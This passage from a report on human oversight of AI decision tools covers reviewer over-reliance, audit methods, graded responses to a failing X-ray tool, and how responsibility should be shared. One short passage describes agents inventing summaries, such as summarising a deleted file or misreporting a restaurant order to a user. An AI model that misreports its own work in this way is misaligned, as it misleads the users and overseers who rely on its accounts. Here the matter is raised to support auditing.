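Averages can also hide a group for which the tool does harm. In the earlier example, people are right 80% of the time without the tool, 98% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice, so a tool that is right in 90% of cases raises their accuracy to about 90%. But if the tool is right in 95% of 900 ordinary cases and only 45% of 100 unusual ones, people's accuracy on the unusual cases is about 55%. If they would have been right on 80% of the unusual cases without the tool, it causes about 25 extra mistakes in those 100 cases, even though overall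 accuracy is still about 90%.

#### Signs of fading attention

Audits take time, so quicker signals are useful as early warnings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews become shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers spend longer on more complex cases, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. Reviewers can also get faster with practice, so shorter reviews are a reason to audit sooner but don't prove complacency.

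Missed planted errors are more direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a deployer respond to them with a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest testing the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file, since any summary it returned would be invented. Auditors can also compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, which would catch errors like that of a Magentic-UI user who wrongly believed a restaurant order had three items.

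This monitoring is also surveillance of employees, as the paper acknowledges, and managers could use the data to judge individual performance. People also change their behaviour to meet a target. If reviewers must spend at least two minutes on each case, some will leave the case open while they do something else. A deployer can reduce both problems by reporting times for whole teams and judging the review process by audited results.

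### Monitoring provenance tools

Deployers need to audit provenance tools in a similar way, using files whose origin they already know. A newsroom or platform can regularly run its own AI images and photographs through the tool and count missed labels and false labels. The test set should include compressed copies, screenshots and lightly retouched photographs, since these have caused errors in practice.

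The deployer should also convert error rates into numbers of files, because even a low rate of false labels can mean many mislabelled files when most pictures are genuine photographs.

Signed records need a separate test, because the list of trusted signers can go out of date without any visible change in the software. The deployer should record when its validator last updated that list and whether it checks for revoked certificates. It can also keep a few files for testing the validator: one with a valid signature, one with an expired certificate, one with a revoked certificate and one from an unknown signer. If the validator accepts the file with the revoked certificate, as Adobe's did with a falsified Nikon image, staff should stop treating a valid result as sufficient evidence until someone fixes the problem.

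A platform should also test what readers believe, using true and false posts, with and without labels.

### Responses to doubtful output

When an audit, a complaint or a reviewer raises doubts about a tool, the deployer has several options short of switching it off. The right response depends on how strong the evidence is, how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it.

The mildest response is to warn reviewers that output quality is doubtful. A specific warning, such as "this tool has made more errors on scans from the new machine", helps them see where to look, unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. Warning reviewers takes little effort, but they may ignore it, and a quality signal that misses many errors can make them check unflagged outputs less.

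If an error could cause serious harm, the deployer can require independent evidence before anyone acts. The evidence should come from a source the tool's mistake could not have affected. In Robert Williams's case, an alibi would have met this test, but the line-up did not.

A second reviewer helps most if they see neither the tool's advice nor the first reviewer's answer. The deployer also needs a rule for when the two reviewers disagree. Sending the case to a senior colleague is safer than letting the tool's advice break the tie, because the quality of that advice is in doubt.

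Delay is most useful before an action that is hard to reverse. Suppose a benefits office has a tool that recommends stopping a family's payments, and the tool is wrong 30% of the time. Waiting a week costs €100 if the recommendation is right, and prevents €2,000 of harm if it is wrong and the office uses the week to find the mistake. The expected cost of waiting is €70 and the expected benefit is €600. But if the tool instead recommends investigating a report of child abuse, waiting may itself cause irreversible harm.

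The deployer can also withdraw the tool's advice only in the cases where the tool does badly. This is better than a warning when people tend to follow the advice even after learning that it may be wrong. The tool can keep running on those cases with its output hidden from reviewers, so that auditors can see whether it improves.

Suspending the tool altogether makes sense if it lowers accuracy in most cases, if one error could be catastrophic, or if nobody can tell which cases are affected. The deployer then needs enough people who can do the work without it. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital that reduced its staff to match would face about 79% more reading on the day it suspended the AI. Rushed radiologists might then perform worse than they normally do without AI, so the hospital has to plan in advance for extra staff or a slower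 service.

### An audit below the break-even level

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to advise on 1,000 X-rays a week. As before, its staff are right 80% of the time alone, 98% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. The tool therefore helps only if it is right more than about 77% of the time. Earlier audits found that it was right 92% of the time, so staff using it were right about 92% of the time too.

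The hospital then installs a new X-ray machine, which soon takes half of the images. Three weeks later, an audit of 200 X-rays finds that the tool was right in 142, or 71%. The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 77%, so the tool is probably now doing harm. When the tool is right 71% of the time, staff who use it are right about 75% of the time, less often than they would be alone.

The hospital should first delay irreversible treatment based on these X-rays until someone has read them without the tool. It should then split the audit by machine. The tool was right in 92 of 100 images from the old machine but only 50 of 100 from the new one. Allowing for chance, its accuracy on the new images is probably no higher than 60%, far below the break-even level.

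The table compares the options, assuming that unaided staff do equally well on images from both machines. The warning in the second row is assumed to raise staff accuracy from 20% to 45% when the advice is wrong, but to lower it from 98% to 92% when the advice is right.

| Response | Correct decisions per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|
| Leave the tool on | 754 |
| Leave it on with a warning | 784 |
| Suspend it completely | 800 |
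| Withdraw it for the new machine only | 859 |

The warning helps, but staff would still do better without the tool. Suspending it completely would remove good advice on images from the old machine, so the best response is to withdraw it only for images from the new one. If the hospital could not tell which machine had taken each image, complete suspension would be the best remaining option.

The hospital also has to deal with the roughly 1,500 decisions staff made on images from the new machine in those three weeks. At these rates, about 615 were wrong, compared with 300 if staff had worked without the tool. The hospital should have someone read those X-rays again without it, starting with the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

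The hospital should set a standard for restoring the advice before it does so. If the provider updates the tool and it gets 88 of 100 new images right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 93%. That is above the break-even level, so the hospital could restore the advice and audit the tool more often for a while. It should also measure the recovery rate again.

The law could require a stronger response than this calculation supports. Once Article 26 applies to such a tool, a hospital that has reason to think the tool presents a risk must suspend "the use of that system" and inform the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't mention partial withdrawal, so the hospital would need to check whether using the tool only with the old machine was enough to comply.

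### Staffing, incentives and responsibility

Over-reliance can result from a staffing plan. Suppose a deployer receives 400 recommendations a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 20 hours, but one person working eight hours without a break has only 72 seconds for each. Training can't close that gap, so the deployer has to hire more people, check fewer cases and choose them well, or use the tool less.

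Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes work among several people in shifts. They also recommend removing targets that reward output alone and keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval. For example, a loan officer who earns a commission on each loan shouldn't check the tool's recommendation to grant a loan.

Reviewers also need to know the subject, and a deployer shouldn't leave them to judge whether they know enough. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) criticises remedies for over-reliance that assume people recognise when a task is beyond their competence. A deployer can instead assign cases based on reviewers' audited results on similar ones.

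When something goes wrong, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. Green reports that after Williams's arrest, the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police for how they had used it. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who supplied the system and those who chose to use it bore more responsibility than the officers who followed it.

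The officers could still have asked for an alibi, so Green's argument doesn't excuse them completely. A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party could control. Developers should answer for errors they knew about and did not disclose, and for designs that make checking difficult. Deployers should answer for choosing the tool, staffing, and failing to act on audits. Reviewers should answer for ignoring contrary evidence if they had the time, training and authority to act on it.

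In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, so it is weak evidence about who should be held responsible for a particular error.

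The people a decision affects may have no role in reviewing it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professionals who use AI systems. Appeals give affected people a way to correct a decision and can show deployers errors that their reviewers missed. But people who wrongly receive a benefit are unlikely to appeal, and others may never learn that the decision was wrong, so a low number of complaints is not evidence that the tool works.
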